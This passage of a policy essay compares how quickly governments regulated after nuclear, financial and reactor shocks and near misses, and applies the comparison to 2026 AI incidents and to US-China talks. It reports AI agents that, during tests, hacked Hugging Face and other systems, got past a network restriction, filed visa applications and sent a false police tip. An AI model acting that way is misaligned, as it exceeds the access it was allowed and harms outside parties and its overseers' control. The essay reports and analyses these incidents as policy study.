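| Reforms after 2008 | 5y 1m | 1y 10m | 2y 8m | 4y 6m | 9y 6m |
| Chernobyl convention | about 2y 4m | 5m | 1m | 6m | about 2y 10m |

The lag from shock to rules in force ranges from six months for the Chernobyl convention to twelve years for the IAEA.

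The UN is the only case in which the institution clearly addresses the danger described in the warning. Bohr feared an arms race between the great powers, but the IAEA did not control their weapons. The Soviet designer warned about control rods, but the convention covers notifying other countries after an accident. Warburg warned about speculation with borrowed money, which the Securities Act did not limit. The Federal Reserve's first limits on such borrowing took effect in October 1934, five years and seven months after his warning.

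### How the choice of dates changes the answer

The IAEA began work twelve years after Hiroshima but only three years and eight months after Eisenhower proposed it. A sceptic could use the twelve-year figure, or measure to the start of comprehensive safeguards, which cover all of a country's nuclear material. The first such agreement under the NPT, with Finland, took effect in February 1972, more than 26 years after Hiroshima.

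Experts needed much less time to design a system of control. The US Secretary of State set up a committee in January 1946, and its consultants wrote a plan in under ten weeks, finishing by 16 March. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) laid the groundwork for the Baruch Plan. The lack of a plan can therefore explain very little of the twelve-year lag.

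For the United Nations, the lag depends on whether it is counted from the start or the end of the Second World War. Governments signed the Charter almost six years after the fighting began but two months before Japan formally surrendered, so a lag counted from the end would be negative.

The gap after Chernobyl is very different if the rules that count are those on running reactors safely. The Convention on Nuclear Safety took effect in October 1996, ten and a half years after the accident. For the 2008 crisis, the gap depends more on which warning counts. If the CFTC's questions of May 1998 count, the lag from warning to shock is ten years and four months. If only Rajan's warning was clear enough, it is three years and one month.

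### The warnings that came to nothing

People found every warning in the table by looking back from a disaster, so each one was followed by a disaster. Hindsight bias makes such warnings look better than they were, because people overestimate how predictable an event was once they know how it ended.

Babson reminded his audience in September 1929 that he had given the same warning in each of the previous two years. Share prices nearly doubled between his 1927 prediction and their peak two days before the 1929 speech. The Federal Reserve had no obvious way to tell that his third warning was better than his first.

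Some nuclear warnings have not come true either. In 1960 the British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said it was certain that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years if the arms race continued. The Franck Report warned that an enemy might find a surprise attack irresistible, and that the United States could protect itself only by scattering its industry and the people of its largest cities across the country.

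Other warnings are hard to classify. President Kennedy said in March 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. He may have exaggerated the danger, or fears like his may have helped produce the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which then reduced the danger.

If one warning in twenty is right, a government that acts on all twenty benefits overall only if the precaution works and the harm it prevents is more than twenty times the cost of one precaution. Rajan made a similar argument in 2005, when he told central bankers that they could not keep citing uncertainty as a reason not to act if doing nothing might have bad enough consequences. This argument is a better reason to act on a warning about AI than the fact that Bohr and Rajan turned out to be right.

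### These lags beside the pace of AI

One way to compare these lags with the pace of AI is by the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) both estimated that this length was doubling about every four months.

At that rate, there would be about one doubling in the five months between Chernobyl and the adoption of the two conventions, five or six in the 22 months between the failure of Lehman Brothers and the Dodd-Frank Act, and 36 in the twelve years between Hiroshima and the IAEA. Thirty-six doublings multiply a number by about 69 billion, which would lengthen a task from one hour of a person's work to nearly eight million years.

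This calculation illustrates scale and is not a forecast. No one knows how long the doubling will continue, and the result depends heavily on the assumed rate. METR (2026), the research group whose tests the estimates draw on, found in *Time Horizon 1.1* that the doubling time since 2019 had averaged 196 days. At that rate, there would be about 22 doublings in twelve years, and the final figure would be more than ten thousand times smaller. The ability to complete longer tasks also doesn't necessarily make an AI system more dangerous.

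The calculation suggests that an AI agency negotiated over twelve years could start work when AI systems are very different from those its founders had in mind. Scholars face a smaller version of this problem. Hatz noticed that early work on the nuclear analogy looked to the 1940s and more recent work to later treaties and regulation, and she suggested that the most relevant comparison might change faster than researchers can study it.

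### What would make the lags comparable

A proper comparison of the gaps between warning and action would need the same rule for choosing the first warning in every case. The rule could be to use the earliest dated statement that explained how the harm would happen and reached someone with the power to prevent it. The comparison would also need to record whether each warning was secret, because voters and legislators could not have acted on a secret one such as Bohr's memorandum.

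Researchers who compare these lags should use rules of similar strength, such as two duties to report accidents. They should also include cases in which governments never acted. Statisticians treat such a case as a lag of at least the time elapsed so far. The United States presented the Baruch Plan in June 1946, and governments have still not agreed to it, so its lag is at least eighty years, much longer than any in the table.

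A lag also matters more when the danger grows quickly. The United States had two atomic bombs at the end of 1945 and about 5,500 nuclear weapons at the end of 1957, the year the IAEA was founded, so its stockpile doubled more than eleven times. The face value of privately traded derivatives doubled between four and five times, from over $28 trillion when Born's agency asked its questions to about $673 trillion in mid-2008. Both figures are crude measures of danger, since one large bomb can do more damage than several small ones, and many derivatives cancel one another out. Researchers would have to agree on what to count before they could make a similar estimate for AI.

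## Can a near miss do the work of a catastrophe?

Governments could avoid both a disaster and the long wait after it if a near miss alarmed them enough to act. Something like this happened after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and, on a smaller scale, after the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979 and the Morris computer worm in 1988. It did not happen in 1998, when Long-Term Capital Management, a heavily indebted investment fund, almost collapsed.

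### The Cuban missile crisis

On 14 October 1962, an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October, and six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

The world may have come closest to nuclear war at sea, on 27 October. The National Security Archive (2012), a research institute in Washington, published documents on four Soviet submarines near the blockade. The US Navy did not know that each carried a nuclear torpedo, which the captains had spoken orders to use if an American attack holed the hull. The Navy planned to drop small explosive charges to signal submarines to surface. The US government explained the procedure to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, but the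 captains later said they never received the message.

That night one of the submarines, B-59, surfaced to charge its batteries. American aircraft flew low over it with searchlights and fired their cannons close by. According to accounts that the National Security Archive (2022) collected from other officers, the submarine's captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun, ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer was blocking the narrow stairway, which delayed Savitsky's descent. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and calmed him down. The officers who described Savitsky's order were speaking decades later and had not seen the exchange. Arkhipov had been there, but in public he described the use of a nuclear weapon only as a possibility.

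The commanders left the incident out of their report to Moscow and tried to suppress the story for almost forty years. Kennedy and Khrushchev therefore seem to have negotiated in 1963 without knowing about it. They were alarmed by what they did know, including their struggle to communicate during the standoff.

### The agreements of 1963

During the crisis, an official message between the two leaders typically took about six hours to arrive. Both governments had already proposed faster communication. According to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, the United States suggested "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government in April 1962, and the Soviet Union made a similar proposal in July. But the Soviet proposal was part of a plan for general disarmament, and Moscow would not separate it from that plan.

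In December, six weeks after the crisis, the United States proposed that governments adopt such measures one at a time. It signed the hotline agreement with the Soviet Union on 20 June 1963, less than eight months after the crisis ended. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* says the timing was no coincidence. This is convincing, because the idea was not new and the main change was that the Soviet Union would now accept it as a separate measure. The hotline was also cheap and did not limit anyone's weapons. The United States used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 to prevent misunderstandings about the movements of its fleet.

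The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. In *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, Burr and Montford (2003) trace the talks back to October 1958, when fallout from tests was already alarming the public. The main obstacle was underground tests, because instruments could not always distinguish them from earthquakes. The United States at first wanted inspectors to make about 20 visits a year to suspicious sites. It later thought eight to ten would be enough, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. The Soviet Union offered two or three at most.

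The crisis made both sides more eager to agree but did not close this gap. They settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, where neither side needed inspectors on the other's territory. The United States had suggested such a treaty in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev rejected it until late spring 1963. He changed his mind after secret messages between the leaders and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy that June. Both governments also had reasons unrelated to Cuba. The United States wanted to isolate China before it built a bomb, and the Soviet Union feared a nuclear-armed West Germany.

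The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* (2026) credits the near miss, after two decades of escalation, with leading to effective treaties. The test ban reduced fallout but did much less to slow the arms race, because the superpowers moved their tests underground and made them routine.

### Three Mile Island and the industry's inspectors

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at a reactor on Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped through it, although a light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and the small release of radiation caused no detectable injuries.

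An earlier near miss had not prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio while the reactor was running at low power. Engineers at the company that had designed both reactors wrote memos about how the Davis-Besse operators had responded, but the warning did not reach the operators in Pennsylvania.

President Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which reported in October 1979. The commission wanted strict government standards but thought that meeting them did not guarantee safety, so it told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". The utilities were already planning to do so, and in December they opened the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its first president, Eugene Wilkinson, was a retired admiral who had commanded the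 first nuclear submarine, and INPO borrowed heavily from the navy's methods of training and inspection.

INPO sends teams to each plant, including staff on loan from other companies, to watch how people work. In the 1980s it began giving each plant a grade from 1 to 5. It kept its reports confidential, but its president presented the grades at a closed meeting of chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant had to face his peers. The utilities' mutual insurance company also required its members to belong to INPO.

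Joseph Rees explains the operators' motive in the title of his book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Each company had invested heavily in reactors, and another accident at any of them could turn the public and the government against them all. Most utilities were also regional monopolies at the time, so a company could help another run its reactor better without losing customers.

Peer pressure had limits, and at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, it had little effect until a regulator stepped in. INPO complained for years about the plant's management. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then criticised the company's leaders directly to its board, and the president resigned.

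The NRC changed too. *Three Mile Island*, by the agency's historian, calls the accident the most important event in fifty years of American nuclear regulation. Ten years after the accident, the NRC reported substantial changes across the industry, although it was partly assessing its own work.

### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between computers across the early internet. He apparently did not expect it to spread so fast. It infected the same machines repeatedly until they became too slow to use. By a rough estimate, it affected 6,000 computers, a tenth of the network. It did not destroy any files, though a malicious author could easily have made it do so.

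No emergency team or agency was ready for such an event, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. Within a day or two, programmers at several universities worked out how to stop the worm, but they had trouble sharing the answer because many sites had disconnected from the network. Later that month the Pentagon's research agency, which had paid for much of the early internet, set up the first Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University. The team gave people one place to report security problems and receive warnings.

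The agency could act this quickly because it needed only its own money and a willing university. The team could not force software companies to fix their products, so no company had a strong reason to oppose it.

### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management was a hedge fund, a private investment fund for wealthy clients. Its partners included two Nobel prize-winning economists. At the start of 1998 it had less than $5bn of investors' money and had borrowed more than $120bn. A fall of about 4 per cent in the value of its holdings would have wiped it out. It also held derivatives with a face value of more than $1 trillion.

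Russia defaulted on some of its debt in August 1998. Frightened investors around the world moved into the safest assets, and many of the fund's supposedly separate bets lost money together. On 23 September the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together the fund's main lenders and trading partners. Fourteen of them put in about $3.6bn in return for 90 per cent of the fund, and the government contributed no money.

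Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress on 1 October that the fund's failure could have damaged the economies of many countries. But he doubted that regulating hedge funds in the United States would work, because they could move abroad. Brooksley Born called the episode a wake-up call, but Congress imposed its moratorium on her agency that month.

In April 1999 a group of senior regulators recommended that hedge funds disclose more and that banks lend to them more carefully. Congress did not pass the disclosure rules, and in 2000 it loosened the regulation of derivatives.

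### Why this near miss led to no new rules

| Near miss | Who felt threatened | Remedy at hand | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | Leaders on both sides | Two existing proposals | Hotline in eight months, test ban in nine |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Every company with a reactor | The navy's methods | INPO in nine months |
| Morris worm, 1988 | People who ran the network | None planned, but an emergency team was cheap | Response team within a month |
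| Long-Term Capital Management, 1998 | The fund's lenders, until the rescue | Questions from one agency, but no draft rules | Reports, then a ban on most regulation |

The lenders in 1998 were frightened, but their rescue removed the immediate threat to them. The danger remained after 1962 because both superpowers kept their missiles, and after 1979 because the other reactors kept running. The 1998 rescue also seemed to show that private firms could deal with a crisis at no cost to taxpayers.

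People often treat a lucky escape as a success. In 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University described experiments in which people, including NASA staff, judged the manager of a flawed space mission. They rated the manager about as highly when luck alone had saved the mission as when it had simply succeeded. Dillon and Tinsley later found, with Matthew Cronin, that people took more care when they thought of a near miss as a disaster that almost happened rather than one that did not happen.

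These explanations fit the four cases, but it is easy to find differences between cases once the outcomes are known. The strength of the opposition may matter just as much. Powerful officials and banks were already resisting derivatives rules before the fund failed, while the remedies in the other three cases took little from anyone who could have blocked them.

### The AI incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three other organisations' systems during tests. Later disclosures involved government websites. Anthropic agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's site between May and August, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). An Anthropic model also sent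 a false tip about a homicide to the police in Philadelphia, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

By early November, no disclosed incident had caused widespread deaths or more than $1bn of damage, the law firm Baker Botts noted in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The incidents were near misses in that they exposed a danger, but nobody knows how close any of them came to causing serious harm. Muncaster reported that OpenAI itself called the attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot".

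The companies responded first. In August OpenAI paused some work on its Astra model and suspended one type of training for two weeks. Anthropic said the same month that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after another OpenAI agent got past a network restriction, the company, which had already stopped one training run, said it would also stop training, testing or running its most capable models with access to tools. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved a release planned for October. These pauses delayed the companies' work and probably cost them money, but they were voluntary, and each company could decide when to end its own.

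The table lists the main public responses and whether they had begun before OpenAI's disclosure.

| Date | Response | Already under way by 21 July? |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Bill for an AI "kill switch" in Congress | Probably, since two days is very little time to draft a bill |
| 29 September | Voluntary White House Accord | Partly, since a June order had set up voluntary checks on new models |
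| 30 September | News of an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Yes |
| 4 October | Federal task force on AI | No sign that it was |
| Mid-October | FTC subpoenas; eight states sue OpenAI | The FTC inquiry was |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect | Yes |

The FTC enforces consumer protection law. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported that the agency's inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot have caused it. The later disclosures may have widened the inquiry. In October the agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

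State laws give even less support to the idea that these near misses led to rules. California passed its law in September 2025, and New York had finalized a similar one by April 2026. California's law, as signed, requires a developer to report a loss of control over a model only if that loss of control kills or injures someone. None of the incidents disclosed so far is known to have killed or injured anyone.

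### The Accord beside INPO

Six companies signed the White House Accord ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. They promised internal controls to stop models from gaining unintended access to other systems, a team to check those controls, and an outside auditor, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). President Trump described it as "self-policing". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to set up their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027.

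The Accord resembles INPO less than it first appears to. Under the Accord each company hires its own auditor, while INPO sends a company's peers to inspect it and ranks the results in front of its rivals. An insurer and a regulator also backed INPO, whereas the Accord has no penalties. AI companies may depend on each other's safety in one sense, because a disaster at one could bring strict rules for all. But they compete for the same customers, so they have more reason than the utilities of 1979 to keep their methods secret, and one company might gain from another's accident.

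The government may still turn some of these promises into legal duties. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the new task force, which must report within 120 days of its creation, by about 1 February. Under its charter, it is to consider whether companies should be legally required to report security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Clayton said in October that Americans want to know the government is "the cop on the beat", and that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website.

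### What Congress has done

By early December, Congress had not passed any of the main AI safety bills. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in an emergency, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Companies would have 15 days to report an incident and could be fined $20m a day for defying an emergency order.

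The bill would probably not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. It applies to systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. This supports the view that Lieu and Moran used the attack to promote an idea they already had, rather than designing the bill to prevent similar attacks.

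Senators working on another bill were reportedly moved less by the hacking than by the Anthropic researcher who resigned in September (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). The researcher had warned of much greater harm than any of the incidents had caused. By 16 September, however, Congress reportedly had almost no time left to legislate before the November elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*).

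The Democrats then won both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their seats at 56 in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that a bill's supporters normally need 60 senators to end debate, and 67 senators and 290 representatives to override a presidential veto. If Trump vetoed an AI law that every Democrat supported, overriding him would still take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks mandatory incident reporting and kill switches might attract that much support, but expects stronger rules to fall short unless public concern grows.

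Representatives from both parties have also formed a caucus on AI safety, which plans to assess the causes of future incidents and advise Congress on how to respond. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is revising a bill that grew out of a draft from June, before the incidents became public. The new version would require more incident reporting.

### Whether the victim mattered

Some people think the response was weak because the main victim, Hugging Face, was another AI company. Software developers know it well, but most other people do not use it, and it kept working for those who do. An attack that closed a hospital or an airport would have affected people with no interest in AI, and some of them would have sued.

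The later incidents offer a rough test of this claim, because they involved governments. The breach of the Australian government site became public in late September, and OpenAI disclosed around then that its agents had also probed American government sites. The Accord, the task force and the subpoenas all came within about a month. This timing fits the claim, but it is weak evidence because officials had other reasons to act. A researcher had just resigned in public, the heads of the leading companies were calling for a slower pace, and an election was near.

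The incidents with government victims did not lead to binding rules either, which suggests that the amount of harm matters more than who suffers it. An unfinished visa application frightens few people, even though it reached the State Department. The Morris worm hit universities and research centres, which are little better known to the public than Hugging Face, but it stopped the people who ran the network from working, and they or their funders could create the remedy.

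The public also seems to have been concerned. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said that AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the question combined AI with data centres, which affect electricity bills and neighbourhoods. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, so many may have been thinking about those effects rather than about escaped agents.

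### What would show that a near miss was enough

The clearest evidence would be Congress passing a law, before AI has caused mass harm, that penalises AI companies that fail to report unauthorised access to outside systems, including access during internal tests. The evidence would be stronger if some legislators who had opposed such a requirement before July 2026 then voted for it and gave the incidents as their reason.

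New York's law, which takes effect in January, will not be evidence that a near miss can prompt regulation, because its supporters had won before the near miss. New limits on data centres or chip exports would not be evidence either, because they would not address what went wrong in the tests. A legal duty that came out of the task force's report would be stronger evidence, particularly if the president who called the Accord self-policing signed it.

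A voluntary system could also qualify if it worked like INPO. Researchers could check whether auditors found serious faults, whether companies delayed models because of those faults, and whether a company suffered when it ignored its auditor. If the companies hire auditors by the deadline but no release changes as a result, the incidents of 2026 will look more like the near miss of 1998.

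## When rival powers agree to limits

An American law on reporting AI incidents would not bind a Chinese developer. The two governments would have to agree on shared rules, as the United States and the Soviet Union tried to do for nuclear weapons in 1946. They failed, but 22 years later they jointly persuaded much of the world to accept the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

### Three plans for the bomb

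American consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal Report in early 1946. They thought inspection alone would fail, because if countries could lawfully run plants that enriched uranium, inspectors would have to work out what each government meant to do with the product. They therefore wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make material for a bomb. Any national enrichment plant would then be a violation, whatever its purpose.

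The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would have them all if the system broke down and governments seized the plants on their territory. Governments could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which was supposed to be unusable in a bomb, though Zaidi and Dafoe note that such fuel was not technically possible. The United States would hand over its plants and bombs in stages, with no date set for it to stop making more. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the consultants relied more on openness and Soviet cooperation than on immediate punishment.

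President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the UN, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas and changed the plan. He opened his speech on 14 June 1946 by offering "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a rival plan.

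| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | The authority owns them | Private companies run them under licence or inspection | No international ownership |
| Plants that can make bomb material | The authority owns them | The authority owns or manages them | Countries keep them and promise not to make weapons |
| American bombs | Handed over in the last stage | Given up once controls are working | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
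| Punishment | Mostly left to governments, which would get early warning | Swift and certain, with no veto | Set by each country's own law, with the veto kept |

Baruch also wanted a survey of Soviet uranium as a first step. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union's only bargaining strength was that the Americans didn't know the extent of its uranium deposits or the state of its research. Under the plan, the Soviet Union would have to reveal both while the United States kept its bombs and decided whether to continue.

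The delegates argued most about the veto, which was probably the least important issue. Wallace pointed out that, with or without a veto, countries could act against one that broke the treaty, even by going to war. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto issue was essential, which made it hard for him to give way. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved his plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and everyone understood that it had failed.

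### Whether Stalin would have refused anything

Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks failed for so many reasons that better diplomacy would not have saved them. The main one was that any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown it where to bomb the Soviet programme. The two countries were also quarrelling over Eastern Europe and Iran, and by mid-1946 both were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

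American officials also felt little urgency. Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the uranium and the industry to build a bomb soon, and compared it to an oxcart and the United States to an automobile. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

A simpler explanation is that Stalin would have rejected any plan. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians generally think he was unlikely to accept any form of control, so their account already includes this view. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb. But he added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his, so Stalin may have refused partly because he expected the Americans to keep theirs.

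Events after Stalin's death suggest that he was only part of the problem. His successors joined the IAEA, which he probably would not have done, but they still resisted inspections on Soviet territory in the test ban talks. The change of leader made agreement easier where it required few concessions, but the conflict over inspection lasted for decades. The failure of 1946 is therefore more relevant to AI than if one dictator had caused it. The evidence is uneven, though, because historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones.

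### What each side gave up in 1968

The NPT required much less of the superpowers. Under the treaty, the nuclear-weapon states are the countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member joins as a state without nuclear weapons.

| | Gave | Received |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-weapon states | A promise not to pass on nuclear weapons or help others make them; a promise to share peaceful technology; a promise to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament | Fewer new nuclear powers; no duty to admit inspectors |
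| States without nuclear weapons | A promise never to make or acquire them; IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material | Access to peaceful nuclear technology; the same promise from their neighbours; the promise of disarmament talks |

The states without nuclear weapons had to fight for some of the terms of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The superpowers' drafts of August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Mexico and others pressed for a binding article, and they got a duty to negotiate but no deadline. West Germany, Italy and Japan worried that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, so the United States and Britain offered to open their own civilian plants to inspectors. Several governments also disliked making a permanent promise, so the treaty would last 25 years before members decided whether to extend it, and any member could leave with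 three months' notice. The United States had also promised to defend allies such as West Germany, which gave them a reason to sign that was not in the text.

India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it let five countries keep nuclear weapons and barred all others from acquiring them. France and China did not join until 1992.

By 1968 both superpowers wanted the Non-Proliferation Treaty because each feared what other countries would do with a bomb. China had tested one in October 1964. The United States worried that an ally with its own weapons could drag it into a nuclear war, and the Soviet Union worried above all about West Germany. The Soviet Union had objected for years to an American plan for a NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles and partly crewed by West Germans. Once the United States dropped the plan, negotiators agreed on the treaty's central articles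 by the end of 1966.

### Whether the superpowers first had to be vulnerable

Boudreaux and colleagues argue in a 2025 report, which Hatz summarises, that the NPT became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both saw a benefit in stopping the spread of the bomb. The dates fit this account, since the Soviet Union had a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States in 1962 and about 900 in 1968, close to the American total of 1,054.

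But the superpowers had signed earlier agreements when they were far from equal. In 1959, when the Soviet Union had hardly any missiles that could reach America, both signed the Antarctic Treaty, which banned military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent and let each inspect the other's stations at any time. The Soviet Union had nothing to hide in Antarctica, which is probably why it accepted the kind of inspection there that it refused at home.

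Mutual vulnerability also does not explain the timing of the NPT very well. The dispute over West Germany held up the treaty, and the text followed soon after the two sides settled that dispute. A shared wish to keep other countries from getting the bomb could have been enough to produce the treaty, even if one superpower had been much stronger.

The argument works better for limits on the superpowers' own weapons, which came only in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal. In the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the two countries froze their numbers of missile launchers and restricted missile defences. In *Cold War to Code War*, the campaign group ControlAI takes SALT as proof that bitter rivals can cooperate. SALT does show this, but the agreements came 26 years after the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet stockpile still grew from roughly 9,500 warheads in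 1968 to about 40,000 in 1986.

The United States and China might agree fairly soon to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists or smaller states, but an agreement to limit their own most advanced models would be more like SALT, and probably much harder to reach. Zaidi and Dafoe add that extra nuclear weapons are worth much less once a country can survive an attack and strike back. AI has no obvious point at which a further lead stops being useful, so the country ahead would have more to lose by stopping.

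### Would the leader lock in its advantage?

Boudreaux and colleagues warn that a rival will not see an agreement as fair if it makes one country's lead permanent. The NPT did that for five countries, and nearly every other country eventually joined. But most of those countries either were not close to building a bomb or had an ally to protect them. The Soviet Union in 1946 was a serious competitor that expected to catch up, as China is now. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reported that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, made a similar point about today's talks: the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

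A limit on the size of training runs would favor either the United States or China, depending on where it was set. If both countries stopped at today's level, the United States would keep its better models and larger supply of chips. If the limit were set higher, China could catch up while American companies waited. China might accept the higher limit, but the Trump administration has shown no interest in it.

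Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in the talks, says the United States "must stay ahead". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that China's chipmakers are "probably many years behind". He may be right, but Groves was just as confident that Soviet industry was far behind.

China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, described almost the opposite principle after the September summit. He said fairness between the two countries meant "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage". The Los Angeles Times carried his remarks in *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, an article from a Chinese state media supplement.

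### Do they see the same danger?

Xi Jinping and Donald Trump both say publicly that AI carries risks, but they describe different ones. Before their talks in September, Xi said China and the United States had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump wrote the same day that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026). After they met again in November, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but also said that "whoever wins SI wins", as Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent*. SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's new name for all AI.

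Bessent sees Chinese models as the danger, because hackers use them, and American models as the best defence. On that view, a bigger American lead makes the world safer and an agreement to slow down makes it more dangerous. But the attack on Hugging Face is evidence that the danger comes from losing control of AI, since the agents were American and nobody had told them to attack it. That danger threatens both countries, whoever is ahead, and would give them a better reason to cooperate than a danger that each blames on the other.

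Fear of third parties could also bring the United States and China together, as it did the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1960s. Neither government would gain from a model that helped a terrorist group make a biological weapon. But Chinese companies publish many of their leading models for anyone to download, so a rule against releasing dangerous models would affect them more than it would affect American companies that keep their models private. China would probably want something in return, such as access to chips.

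### What would other countries get?

An AI agreement modelled on the NPT could offer other countries cheap access to advanced models, computing power, and help defending their networks. In return, they would agree either not to train frontier models or to let inspectors check any they trained.

Recent American policy has mostly restricted other countries' access to AI computing power. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department announced that companies would need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. The department wanted to stop Chinese firms from renting those chips in foreign data centres, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* reported that four days later Trump said he would forbid American companies to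 build data centres abroad, although he had not yet discussed this with his advisers. A ban would leave the United States with less to offer countries that accepted limits.

China is courting the same countries. It formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly poorer ones, at a conference in Shanghai in July, according to Asia Times. The superpowers of the 1960s also competed for influence, but both wanted to restrict the bomb. Countries that can choose between American and Chinese AI have little reason to accept limits from either supplier unless both ask for the same ones.

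### The dialogue and the incident channel

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold the first AI talks of Trump's presidency, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Biden administration officials had met Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024. The new talks began in September alongside trade negotiations, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described them as candid and constructive.

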